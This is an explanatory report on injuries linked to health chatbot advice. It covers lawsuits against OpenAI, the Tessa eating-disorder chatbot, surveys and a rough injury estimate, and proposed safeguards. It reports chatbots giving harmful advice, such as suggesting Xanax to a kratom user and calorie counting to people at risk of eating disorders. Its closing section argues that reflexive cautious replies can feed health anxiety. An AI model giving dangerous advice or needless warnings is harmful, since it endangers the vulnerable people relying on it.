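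On the day he died, he told ChatGPT that he felt sick after taking kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports that, according to the suit, the chatbot suggested the sedative Xanax, which he had not asked about, for the nausea and did not warn him that taking it with kratom could kill him.

According to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026), the family acknowledges in its suit that alcohol combined with those two drugs to cause the death. Nelson was already using drugs before the final conversation. The family would have to show that the advice changed what he took that day, or that months of coaching had led him to take greater risks.

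OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), its spokesperson said the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that was no longer available, that ChatGPT does not replace medical or mental health care, and that the company had continued to strengthen its responses in sensitive situations. The family wants the court to order OpenAI to pay damages and pause its healthcare products.

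### Tessa and the eating disorder helpline

An older case shows that a coaching chatbot can give harmful advice without naming a disease or recommending a drug. In spring 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, was preparing to close its helpline and directing people to Tessa, a chatbot designed to help prevent eating disorders. Tessa originally gave answers its designers had written in advance. A 2022 randomised trial by Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, with about 700 women at risk of an eating disorder, found that Tessa modestly reduced their concerns about weight and shape.

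In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, posted that Tessa had advised her to count calories, eat less than she burned and weigh herself regularly. A fitness app might give many customers this advice without harming them, but counting and weighing can be part of an eating disorder, so the advice may make the disorder worse.

NEDA disputed Maxwell's account at first, but took Tessa down on 30 May after seeing her screenshots. Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, explained that an upgrade the previous year had added a feature that answered questions with generative AI. The earlier trial had therefore tested a different program from the one Maxwell used.

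Tessa's advice is well documented, but nobody has shown that it injured anyone. Maxwell tested the chatbot after she had recovered, and she said that she would not have got help if she had found it while she was ill. The case is still relevant to current coaching apps because Tessa did not drift from coaching into diagnosis. It gave standard weight-loss advice on a service for people at risk of eating disorders, and a rule against diagnosis would not have prevented that.

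### Where the lawsuits stand

The Winters, Wan and Nelson suits are all in California state court, and none has reached trial. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes another suit, over advice on mental health treatment, and eight states sued OpenAI separately in October 2026.

An earlier group of cases could affect the three suits described here. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and recommended hearing them in San Francisco. He paused all 12 until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI supported coordination, while two of the plaintiffs opposed it. The eight suits that started the process mostly concern psychological harm, including suicide. All three suits described here came after the order.

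The groups share some legal questions, such as whether ChatGPT counts as a product under California's strict liability rules. If it does, a plaintiff can win by showing that a defective design caused the injury, without showing that OpenAI was careless. A ruling on this in the coordinated cases would probably influence the outcome for Winters and the two families.

### What the cases can show about causation

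A comparison group is less necessary when the injury is rare. Almost nobody develops bromism by chance, so doctors don't need a control group to explain the illness of a man who has eaten sodium bromide for three months and has a huge amount of bromide in his blood. People also rarely start eating sodium bromide, which gives some support to his statement that something prompted the idea.

SUDEP is different because it regularly kills people who have never asked a chatbot anything. It kills about one in every 1,000 adults with epilepsy each year, and roughly three million American adults have epilepsy. If 32% of them use AI for health information, the share that KFF found among all adults, about 960 of those users would die of SUDEP each year even if no chatbot ever gave bad advice. So a death from SUDEP after someone used ChatGPT is, on its own, very weak evidence that the chatbot contributed.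 In Wan's case, the record of the advice and the seizures that reportedly followed it are stronger evidence.

Every lawsuit relies on chat excerpts that may not represent the full conversations. Winters's complaint mentions several hundred messages of medical advice but quotes only a fraction of them. In the rest, ChatGPT might have told him many times to see a doctor, or discouraged him far more often than his lawyers had space to describe. His lawyers also have an interest in making the research on chatbots look as alarming as possible. They cite the Mount Sinai test as showing that ChatGPT Health missed more than half of emergencies, without mentioning how few emergencies that figure came from. They also refer once to a "fatal injury", although Winters survived. The phrase is probably left over from another case and doesn't discredit the chat excerpts, but the complaint presents only one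 side's case, and nobody has yet cross-examined its sources.

There are also fewer independent accounts than lawsuits. Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center represent both Winters and Nelson's parents, as well as the plaintiffs in seven of the 12 coordinated suits. The states' complaints overlap even more. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that they share counsel and contain large identical passages. Lawyers choose clients with severe injuries and damaging transcripts, so we can learn very little about the typical user from these cases.

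A lawsuit can succeed even if other causes contributed to the injury. Winters's lawyers argue that ChatGPT's design was a "substantial factor" in his injury, which is the usual test in California and does not require the design to be the only cause. A jury could accept that alcohol helped to kill Nelson, or that the emergency staff missed something when they examined Winters, and still hold OpenAI partly responsible. A scientist estimating how much harm chatbots cause would instead ask how many of these injuries would have happened without the chatbot.

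The age of the models limits what the cases can show about current products. Winters and Nelson used GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in February 2026, as Engadget reports, and the man with bromism probably used an even older version of ChatGPT. Newer models miss fewer red flags in tests, so they may not give the same answers. But OpenAI's point that the old version is no longer available is a better defence of the current product than an answer to the people who used the old one. Wan died in February 2026, so her conversations were probably more recent than the others, and her case may be harder to attribute to an outdated model.

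The lawsuits could eventually produce much better evidence than they contain now. Before trial, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents, which in these cases should include complete chat logs. Winters's full log would show what he told ChatGPT about his symptoms, how often it advised him to see a doctor, and what he did after each answer.

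## How common is the harm, and who is most at risk?

Nobody knows how many people have been hurt by following a chatbot's health advice, because nobody is keeping count. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the research, found many studies of chatbots' accuracy but a lack of direct evidence on the effects of wrong advice, such as delayed treatment, misused medicines or deaths. Hutnyan (2026), in *Patient use of AI chatbots*, wrote that we know "next to nothing" about patients who use AI on their own.

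### Why nobody is counting

The FDA's injury-reporting rules for device makers mostly don't apply to consumer chatbots, because companies don't sell them as devices. The case of the man who ate sodium bromide is public only because his doctors chose to write about it.

Doctors often don't know that a chatbot was involved. Phreesia's *Your patients are asking AI about their symptoms* reports that nearly half of patients never discuss AI's answers with their provider. Phreesia sells software to clinics, so this is weak evidence, but the finding is plausible. If a patient takes a chatbot's advice to rest and learns three months later that they have thyroid disease, their medical notes will probably record the late diagnosis but not the reason for it.

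The best attempt to find this harm in medical records comes from Denmark. Psychiatrists at Aarhus University searched the records of roughly 54,000 patients with mental illness and found 181 notes that mentioned chatbots, according to Futurism. They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients, most often by worsening or entrenching delusions.

That is about 7 patients in every 10,000, but it isn't a rate of harm. Many of the 54,000 may never have used a chatbot, and doctors there do not routinely ask, as PsyPost's *AI and mental health* points out. The search terms also focused on ChatGPT, so the team probably missed people who used other chatbots. But some of the 38 might have got worse anyway. Aarhus University's *New research* says that such notes have become more common over time, which could mean more harm, more use or more doctors writing it down.

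Other collections draw on people who came forward or whose cases reached the news. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 self-selected accounts of mental health harm, with the stated aim of finding warning signs, not estimating prevalence. Public incident databases rely heavily on the press. The AI Incident Database files several news articles about Sam Nelson's overdose under one entry, while OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) logs the entire Danish study as one incident. The OECD entry also states that chatbot use "directly led to" worse mental health, which the study could not establish. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats databases like these as a source of lower bounds, which seems appropriate.

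Poison centres are well placed to count cases of harm from chatbot advice, since they already ask callers what they took and why. So far, they seem to have published anecdotes and warnings rather than a series of cases. Lassen News' *California Poison Control System warns* quotes a medical director saying that AI assistants can't safely evaluate an exposure. By contrast, Rutgers Health's *When a pregnant woman accidentally took the wrong medicine* describes a chatbot that correctly told the woman to contact Poison Control.

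In a Canadian Medical Association survey, 97% of doctors said they had intervened after a patient followed false or misleading health information from the internet, including AI advice (wording from McGill University's *Expert*, 2026). This figure doesn't isolate harm from chatbots, and a doctor could have answered yes because of a single patient misled by a website.

In the association's survey of 5,000 members of the public, people who followed AI health advice were five times more likely to say that their health had suffered as a result, according to CP24's *Doctors warn against dangers of health misinformation from AI sources* (2026). The absolute risk may still be small, and people who are already ill have more reason to seek advice and are more likely to get worse. In CP24's *False online health information prompts doctors to intervene, survey finds* (2026), the association's president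 instead describes the finding as a fivefold risk of "reporting self-harm", which means something different and was probably a slip.

*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) suggests adapting Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of side effects from medicines, for reporting harm from chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) asks AI companies to share anonymised data on harmful and borderline conversations. A useful count would probably need both, because people won't report harm they never connected to a chatbot, and company data won't show what happened after a user closed the app.

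### What ECRI based its warning on

ECRI, an American non-profit that investigates patient safety, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. The ranking does not show that chatbots injure more patients than any other technology.

ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* says that the organisation draws on incident investigations, reporting databases and its own device testing. Blum (2026), in *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care*, also lists member surveys and literature reviews as sources. ECRI's announcement does not give a number of injuries. Its most specific example is a test in which a chatbot wrongly approved placing a surgical electrode over a patient's shoulder blade, which could cause burns. The error is serious, but it would endanger surgical patients rather than people who ask a chatbot about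 sleep.

ECRI chooses the hazards it considers most urgent, "not necessarily those known to cause the most frequent or severe incidents", according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*. It tested only general-purpose chatbots and left out health products such as ChatGPT Health. The warning is therefore evidence that experienced safety investigators are worried, but it can't be used to estimate how many people have been hurt.

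### How many people skip the doctor?

Surveys show how often people use chatbots instead of seeing a professional, though they can't count injuries either. In KFF's March poll, 42% of people who had used AI for mental health followed up with a professional, compared with 58% of those who had used it for physical health.

Young adults were the least likely to see a doctor after using AI for health advice. Among people aged 18 to 29, 36% had used AI for physical health and 21% had done so without seeing a doctor afterwards, which is more than half of the users in that age group. Of the AI health users aged 18 to 29, 38% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over.

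Among users as a whole, speed was the most common major reason for using health chatbots. KFF found that 65% cited getting information quickly, 41% wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, 36% feeling more comfortable asking in private, and 19% cost.

In June, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam surveyed 3,488 adults for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026). They found that 34% used chatbots for health, close to KFF's 32%. A quarter of all adults had used a chatbot to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Many people therefore ask for a diagnosis outright, without drifting into it from a coaching conversation.

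Unlike the other two surveys, Gallup's survey from October to December 2025 asked whether AI had changed people's minds about seeking care. It asked people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days whether there had been a time when they did not see a provider they "otherwise would have seen" because of what AI told them. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* reproduces this wording. Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* reports that 14% said yes.

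The 14% is more useful than Gallup's projection of 14 million American adults, which is hard to reconcile with its other numbers. Gallup also reports that 25% of adults have used AI for health information. Even if all of them had used it in the past month, 14% of that group would be about 9 million people. To reach 14 million, nearly 40% of adults would have to be recent users. Perhaps the count of recent users included people who read AI summaries in search results.

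Surveys by companies that sell health services report similar effects at higher rates, but their questions are less reliable. In a survey by eHealth, which sells health insurance online, 37% of AI health users said the advice led them not to get care and 30% said it led them to get it (EMARKETER's *Consumers are letting chatbot advice decide whether they seek care* (2026)). The insurer Aflac found that more than 60% of millennials and Gen Z had delayed or skipped routine check-ups while turning to AI, medical search engines and other online content, according to eWeek's *Millions Are Asking AI About Their Health* (2026). Aflac's result doesn't separate chatbots from web pages or show that either caused the delay.

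### A skipped visit may be a good thing

Gallup's question about skipped visits does not separate harmless cases from dangerous ones. A person with a cold who stays at home saves money and frees an appointment, but a person with a blood clot who does the same may die.

Suppose that AI did lead 9 million Americans to skip a visit in a month. If 1% of those visits were needed, 90,000 people missed care they needed, and if 10% were, 900,000 did. We can't tell from the survey which share is closer, and asking the respondents wouldn't have settled it, because someone who skips a visit often doesn't know what the doctor would have found. Similarly, the 19% who told Gallup that AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, and the 11% who said it had recommended something they believed was unsafe, often couldn't know whether they were right.

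The two mistakes also differ greatly in how much harm they do. *Patient-initiated conversational AI between appointments in breast cancer care* argues that the key question is how a chatbot's answer changed the patient's threshold for calling the clinic. An unnecessary trip wastes time and money and causes worry. But a patient on chemotherapy who may have a severe infection needs antibiotics immediately, and reassurance could let them deteriorate when treatment was available. A chatbot could reduce the number of wrong decisions about visits and still do more harm than good if the few remaining mistakes were of this kind.

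### From weekly users to injuries

A rough calculation can show how large the problem might be and which missing facts matter most. It starts with the more than 300 million people who, by OpenAI's count, ask ChatGPT about health each week. It multiplies that number by the share who have an urgent problem, the share of those who get advice that isn't urgent enough, the share of those who delay care as a result, and the share of those who suffer a serious injury because of the delay.

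| | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People asking in a week | 300 million | 300 million | 300 million | Company count |
| Describe an urgent problem | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1% | Guess |
| Get advice that is not urgent enough | 8% | 17% | 52% | Tests on written cases |
| Follow it and delay care | 10% | 25% | 50% | Guess informed by experiments |
| Are seriously injured by the delay | 1% | 5% | 20% | Guess |
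| Serious injuries in a week | 12 | about 1,300 | 156,000 | |

In the middle column, 600,000 people describe an urgent problem, 102,000 of them get advice that isn't urgent enough, 25,500 delay care and 1,275 are seriously injured.

The error rates come from the vignette tests described earlier. ChatGPT-5.5's rate was 8% on high-risk breathing cases, and ChatGPT Health's was 17% with the four textbook emergencies included and 52% without them. The share of people who follow the advice is much less certain. In Denecke and Gabarron's study, between 11% and 36% of people accepted the wrong answers, but the symptoms they read about were invented. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* cites experiments in which people said they would be less likely to follow a chatbot than a doctor.

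The highest estimate is 13,000 times the lowest, and most of that gap comes from two guesses, the share with an urgent problem and the share with a serious injury. Holding both at their middle values and varying the other two inputs gives between 240 and 7,800 injuries a week. Varying the two guesses while holding the other inputs fixed gives between 64 and 25,500. A better estimate of how often users describe an emergency would narrow the range more than a better estimate of how often chatbots get a case wrong, which researchers have already put great effort into measuring. OpenAI could probably estimate how often users describe an emergency from its own conversations.

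The high figure is hard to believe because it would mean about 8 million serious injuries a year, which doctors would surely have noticed even without a reporting system. Twelve a week worldwide could go unnoticed. A figure in the hundreds or low thousands is plausible, but that is a judgment, and changing one guess tenfold would change the result tenfold.

Multiplying the shares is also valid only if they are independent, and they aren't. The most dangerous emergencies may be the easiest to recognise, as ChatGPT Health's perfect score on stroke and meningitis suggests, which would lower the total. But someone who hopes to hear that they can stay at home may play down their symptoms and then readily accept the reply, which would raise the total.

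The calculation covers only delays in emergencies. It leaves out poisonings, bad advice about medicines, slow diseases that go undiagnosed, and diets that worsen an eating disorder. It also excludes other companies' chatbots and doesn't subtract the people whom a chatbot sent to hospital in time.

### Who is most at risk?

The survey evidence of risk is strongest for people without affordable care, although it covers why they use chatbots, not how often they are harmed. In Gallup's survey, 32% of recent users in households earning less than $24,000 said they had used AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. KFF found that uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to use AI for mental health advice (30% vs. 14%), but no more likely to use it for physical health.

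Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. But poorer people who do use them are more likely to have no alternative.

There is much less evidence about people with long, unexplained illnesses. Scott Winters is one example, and it makes sense that someone whom doctors have failed to help would keep asking a chatbot. The closest survey evidence comes from Gallup, which found that 21% of recent users had turned to AI because a provider had dismissed or ignored them. Gallup did not report whether these people were chronically ill or whether the advice hurt them.

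The main surveys, by KFF, Pew and Gallup, interviewed adults, so they don't cover adolescents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* cites a 2025 survey in which 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI companions, 12% of them specifically for emotional support. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* cites a review of 36 cases reported in the media, in which severe outcomes were disproportionately common among adolescents. Adolescents may be more vulnerable, but journalists are also more likely to report a teenager's death than a 50-year-old's. Neither source shows how often ordinary advice on diet or exercise injures young people.

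The evidence of actual harm is strongest for people with severe mental illness, mostly because of the Danish records. But *The Parallel Consultation*, a review for psychiatrists, concludes that the existing reports cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. In one case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several factors and not the primary cause. Østergaard, who led the Danish study, thinks we know enough to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. This is a sensible precaution, since asking patients about chatbot use takes clinicians almost no effort. But because much of this harm involves delusions rather than bad coaching, it shouldn't be used to estimate how often coaching advice, such as a sleep plan, causes harm.

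The concern about eating disorders rests mainly on the Tessa case and what clinicians know about calorie counting. For health anxiety, there is no good estimate of how many people get caught in the reassurance loop.

The evidence on health literacy (the ability to find, understand and use health information) is mixed. Liu and Liu argue that the roughly 80 million Americans with limited health literacy are at particular risk because they can't easily check an answer. In an Australian survey from June 2024, the groups most likely to use ChatGPT for health included people with limited or marginal health literacy, and 61% of those who used it for health had asked at least one question that would typically need clinical advice (RACGP's *Who is most likely to turn to ChatGPT for health*). But only 187 people in the survey had used it for health. In the United States two years later, Kikuchi and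 colleagues found use nearly twice as common among college graduates (44%) as among people with no education beyond high school (23%). Education isn't the same as health literacy, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that the least informed people use chatbots most.

### Compared with what?

An injury that follows a chatbot's bad advice might have happened without the chatbot. In the Oxford study, people who used their usual sources chose the right level of care about as often as chatbot users did. If that holds in real life, many of the people in the bounding calculation would have delayed care anyway. The number of injuries that chatbots add could then be far smaller than the total, and chatbots could even reduce injuries overall if newer ones send more people to hospital than search engines do.

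PBS's *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* reports that about 80% of American adults still sought health information from a professional in the past year. That is reassuring about the population as a whole, but the poll's 80% would include someone who saw a doctor in March and wrongly skipped a visit in October.

For people with no access to care, a chatbot can be useful if it is better than guessing. *ChatGPT becomes a new waypoint in the patient journey*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Wyoming, Oregon and Montana ranked highest for healthcare messages to ChatGPT from "hospital deserts". A chatbot could help someone there decide whether a long drive for care is worth it, but it could also persuade them not to go when they should. We can't tell from message counts which happens more often.

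Using a search engine instead of a chatbot is also becoming a less reliable way to avoid AI answers. In Gallup's survey, 55% of recent users had used AI tools built into web search, such as Google's summaries. Someone who searches for "dizzy when running" may now get an AI-written answer.

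## What makes over-reliance and harm less likely?

Nobody is counting injuries from chatbot advice, so researchers can't directly measure whether a safeguard prevents them. Instead, they measure earlier steps, such as whether a chatbot asks about a symptom before giving advice or whether people reject a wrong answer. Some safeguards improve one of these steps and make another worse.

### Disclaimers and labels

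Disclaimers are supposed to make readers doubtful enough to check the advice. Newer models include them less often, but it isn't clear how much protection users have lost. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, seven of the 15 chatbot exchanges had a disclaimer. The share of participants who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for those seven and from 41% to almost 90% for the other eight. The 89% was for the claim that heartburn is never dangerous, which most participants thought was wrong anyway, so the disclaimer may have contributed little.

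In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) varied where the disclaimer appeared. Fifty-two people rated short texts on finance, medicine and AI, and reported on a five-point scale how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The average was 3.40 when the disclaimer was in bold at the end and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. The differences between placements weren't statistically significant. People can't be influenced by a disclaimer they never saw, so the question probably measured something else, such as how careful they believe they are. The most interesting result of this small student study was one participant's comment that they trusted the AI more because the disclaimer made it seem aware of its limits.

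Telling people that advice comes from an AI doesn't seem to help much either. In the survey experiment *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice somewhat more credible when they thought a nurse had given it, but how intuitive the advice seemed mattered more. This is a problem because false reassurance often seems intuitive, as when a chatbot tells a tired runner, "You're probably dehydrated."

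Denecke and Gabarron suggest making warnings specific to the symptom and including an action, such as calling an ambulance for chest pain. This seems sensible, but it amounts to triage advice, and it works only if the chatbot has recognised the symptom.

### Asking before advising

A chatbot can avoid some wrong answers by asking for the facts it lacks. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested whether models do this, using 500 cases rebuilt from medical conversations and questions so that each patient's information arrived in up to three stages. At each stage, the right response was either to ask for more information or to recommend self-care, a non-urgent appointment or urgent care.

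Eleven models answered 269 of these stages. When the right response was to ask a question, they did so 19% of the time. With a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented, they did so 33.5% of the time. Most often, they recommended a non-urgent appointment instead. The researchers capped reply length, which may have cut off some questions at the end, so the true figures could be somewhat higher.

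A question at the end of a long reply may not help much. When the researchers typed "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" into ChatGPT-5.5, it recommended sitting down and sipping water, gave more than ten reasons to call 911, listed common causes, and only then asked whether the user could walk steadily. Each part was reasonable, but a dizzy person would have to read all of it to find out what to do next.

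More specific instructions can make chatbots ask questions before they give advice. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* tested three models with an instruction to ask the questions most likely to change the urgency of the case before giving any advice. Without this instruction, 9 of 12 first replies included self-care advice before the patient had answered anything; with it, none did.

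But the models still missed an important question. One simulated patient blamed food poisoning for their vomiting, but had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can be fatal. The patient would mention diabetes only if asked. Before the script revealed the skipped insulin, diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it. The sample is tiny, but it shows that a model can ask several sensible questions and still miss the one that matters.

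Answering questions first can also make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday choices such as buying earbuds or renting a flat. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke a requirement in their brief. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of these faulty recommendations unchanged, and the others accepted 39%.

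People who were asked questions also accepted more of the correct recommendations, 76% compared with 61%. The questions made people more accepting in general but not noticeably worse at telling good advice from bad, since the gap between acceptance rates for correct and faulty recommendations was about the same in both groups (24 and 22 percentage points). More worryingly, people accepted 60% of the faulty recommendations when the error concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it didn't. Someone who has answered three questions about a headache may similarly assume that the chatbot has ruled out the dangerous causes.

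Chatbots should still ask questions, because users who don't know which facts matter have no other way to supply them. Users may be more patient than developers expect. In the first round of Sayres and colleagues' research, eight of ten people preferred a chatbot that asked questions for four turns before answering. A chatbot could limit users' false confidence by stating which danger signs it hasn't asked about.

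### Fixed rules for red flags

Software can check each message for red flags before the language model sees it. *ECHO* (2026) describes a health assistant with two such checks. The first searches for fixed patterns, such as a medicine's name close to a word about self-harm. If a message matches, the software shows the patient's emergency contacts and the language model never replies. The second check is a classifier, a smaller program that sorts messages into categories. It looks for dangerous messages that contain no obvious warning words. If it detects an acute medical risk, the assistant tells the user to get emergency care.

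Fixed patterns work the same way every time, and a clinician can read them and add what is missing. But they handle ordinary language badly. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, one scripted patient wrote "chest hurt" and another wrote "no chest pain breathing ok". A simple search for "chest pain" would miss the first patient and raise an alarm for the second. A classifier can handle both, but its mistakes are harder to predict.

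A language model still needs rules even when its answers are made more consistent. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* tested a model on Japanese symptom descriptions with the randomness in its replies reduced to almost zero. Its answers became more reproducible, but it still underestimated the urgency of red-flag cases.

### Stating uncertainty so that people can use it

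A chatbot's "probably" can warn users that it might be wrong, but not what to do about it. Users may not even notice the doubt, since Denecke and Gabarron's participants rated tentative replies as confident too. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on a model that expressed uncertainty in the first person. Lower reliance helps only if people become more sceptical of wrong answers than of right ones, and a model's own confidence is a poor guide to which answers are wrong.

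A chatbot is more useful when it states what it can't determine and what would change its advice. Instead of telling the light-headed runner "this is probably dehydration", it could write, "I can't tell dehydration from a heart rhythm problem in a chat. Don't run again until a doctor has checked you. If you faint, call an ambulance." The user then doesn't have to judge how much doubt "probably" implies.

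Denecke and Gabarron also suggest probability ranges and visual risk indicators, which their survey did not test. Showing probabilities could backfire, because a 5% chance of a blood clot in the lung may sound reassuring to a patient, while a doctor would want to investigate it.

### Keeping coaching and medicine apart

Liu and Liu propose that a chatbot split its reply when a message mixes coaching with medicine. If a user sends a sleep log and asks what their score on a clinical questionnaire means, the chatbot would help with sleep and refer the user to a clinician about the score. Liu and Liu call this a conceptual safeguard and point out that medical content can still leak into the coaching, because the model processes the whole message.

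A user might paste in a blood test showing low iron and ask for a meal plan. If the chatbot declines to interpret the test but then writes a plan full of red meat and lentils, it has acted on a diagnosis without telling the user. Liu and Liu suggest hiding the restricted information from the part of the system that does the coaching. But hiding a kidney test could lead the coach to recommend a high-protein diet to someone it might harm. A better design would probably let a medical check block the coach's plan without letting the test results shape the plan in other ways.

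A handover also has to give the user something to take to a clinician. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* tested an instruction that asked for a short summary the patient could read aloud. The models produced one in 10 of 12 conversations with the instruction and in none without it. The researchers counted the summaries but didn't have clinicians rate their usefulness.

Google has tested a more developed version, which prepares people for an appointment by gathering background, helping them rank their questions and writing a summary. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a plain chatbot built on the same model. In the Google Health app, 802 American adults had 866 conversations with one or the other. The preparation chatbot fitted the patient's health context in 98.9%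 of cases, a rate 8.5% higher than the plain chatbot's.

The researchers all worked for Google, and they call for further studies of what happens during and after the visit. The study also concerned people preparing to see a clinician. Someone who only wanted a sleep plan and doesn't intend to see a doctor is harder to hand over to a clinician.

### Review by a clinician

A clinician who reads a chatbot's reply before the patient does can correct it, but that takes time. Spending one minute on one message from each of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health in a week would occupy about 125,000 clinicians full-time. A general-purpose chatbot could send only a small share of its replies for review, so it would first need a way to identify the risky ones.

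Review is more practical in a clinic, but the reviewer may have many errors to catch. *A locally deployed large language model for pathology-informed and nurse-reviewed communication support* tested a small model meant to work under nurses' supervision in bladder cancer care. The model recognised 71.1% of red flags in written scenarios and gave unsafe reassurance in 9.3% of its outputs. A nurse would need to spot roughly one unsafe draft in every 11, and might be swayed by it, as some physicians were in the CORA study.

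Reviewers also miss errors when they can't see the relevant information. Ng, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *COACH meets QUORUM*, describe a lifestyle coach called COACH, built into a Dutch diary app for people who have or have had cancer. It uses GPT-4o to find patterns in a user's diary and combines them with advice from a cancer information website. QUORUM is the researchers' method for evaluating it, which asks three groups different questions:

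- Nineteen users judged whether the advice fitted their situation and whether they would follow it.
- Six cancer information specialists judged whether the advice was correct.
- Two developers checked claims against the diary and the website.

Users rated their likelihood of following the tips at 3.90 out of 5 on average, and the specialists rated correctness at 4.02. But the developers found that 21% of 66 claims about users' diaries were inconsistent with the data, and they couldn't trace 22% of 31 advice statements to the website. That second figure fell to 11% when they excluded harmless additions, such as naming yoghurt as a source of protein. They found no harmful advice.

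The specialists couldn't have caught the diary errors, because the researchers had withheld the diaries for privacy. If a coach says a user sleeps badly after exercise, an expert without the diary can confirm only that this happens to some people. The users had their own diaries, but their ratings and comments didn't suggest that they had noticed serious errors. The sample was small, and the three groups didn't all rate the same answers. Even so, the results are a reason not to rely on satisfaction scores or expert approval alone.

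### Clinicians' criteria and independent audits

Developers can also use clinicians' judgments during training and testing, as OpenAI does with HealthBench. This affects every reply and avoids the bottleneck of reviewing each one. But clinicians don't always agree. Among the specialists who rated COACH, one gave an average of 4.88 for correctness and another gave 2.75, although they didn't rate identical sets of answers. A developer has to decide whose judgment to train on, and averaging the ratings may hide a disagreement about safety.

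Training a model for medicine isn't enough by itself. Even with the short instruction, HuatuoGPT-o1, a specialised medical model, failed to recommend urgent care in 56.9% of the urgent cases in CARE-Bench, the worst result of the 11 models.

An independent audit could find such failures before release. The Mount Sinai results on ChatGPT Health came too late to influence its launch. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that a triage score can depend on the format of the test, so a company could advertise whichever result looked best. To prevent this, auditors should choose their formats and scoring in advance and report results for each format.

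Hua and colleagues withheld 61 of their 123 test cases from the public release to make it harder for developers to train models on the answers. An audit can also go out of date. One model tested in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* was OpenAI's "chat-latest", a name that can refer to a different model from one month to the next.

### A sleep coach hears about chest pain

Suppose a 52-year-old woman asks a sleep coach to move her bedtime because she keeps waking at four. She adds that since Monday her chest has felt tight when she climbs stairs, and that the tightness eases when she sits down. New chest tightness on exertion is a red flag because it can mean the heart isn't getting enough blood.

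A fixed rule should catch this before the coach writes anything. It would need to connect "chest" with words such as "tight", "heavy" and "pressure", since she never wrote "pain". The software would then show a message written by clinicians, telling her to call an ambulance if the tightness is there now, comes on at rest, or comes with breathlessness, sweating or faintness, and otherwise to get medical help today and avoid exertion until then. The message doesn't need to name a disease. If she had written only that the stairs "feel harder this week", the rule would probably have missed it, and the coach would have had to ask what she meant.

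The coach should also ask whether she has the tightness now, because the answer determines whether she needs an ambulance or a same-day assessment. It should give the advice without waiting for her reply, since neither answer makes it safe to go back to discussing bedtimes. Questions about stress or coffee would be harmful at this point because they imply a benign explanation, and Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that she might accept it more readily because the coach had asked.

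To keep coaching separate from medicine, the coach should leave the sleep plan for later, because a new bedtime schedule below the warning could make the chest problem look like one item among several. The coach can write a summary for her to read to a clinician, covering when the tightness started, what brings it on and what the coach hasn't asked about, such as heart disease and medicines. The summary should also list the cause as unknown. When she returns next week, before suggesting evening exercise to help her sleep, the coach can ask whether anyone has examined her.

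### The case against too much caution

The same reply could harm someone else. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a message from a user whose chest pain doctors had evaluated more than 20 times and found benign. The doctors had also advised the user to stop seeking reassurance. Gemini replied that it wasn't a medical professional and that the user should see a provider if worried, which is the kind of reassurance-seeking the doctors were trying to prevent. ChatGPT advised against an emergency visit, suggested ways to manage anxiety, and told the user to get help if the symptoms were new or severe.

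Guo and colleagues argue that needless warnings can feed health anxiety and OCD. An anxious person may check their body more often, ask for tests they don't need or restrict their diet. Someone afraid of contamination may damage their skin by washing, or stay away from a clinic even when they are ill. Guo and colleagues also suspect that companies write cautious replies partly to protect themselves from liability.

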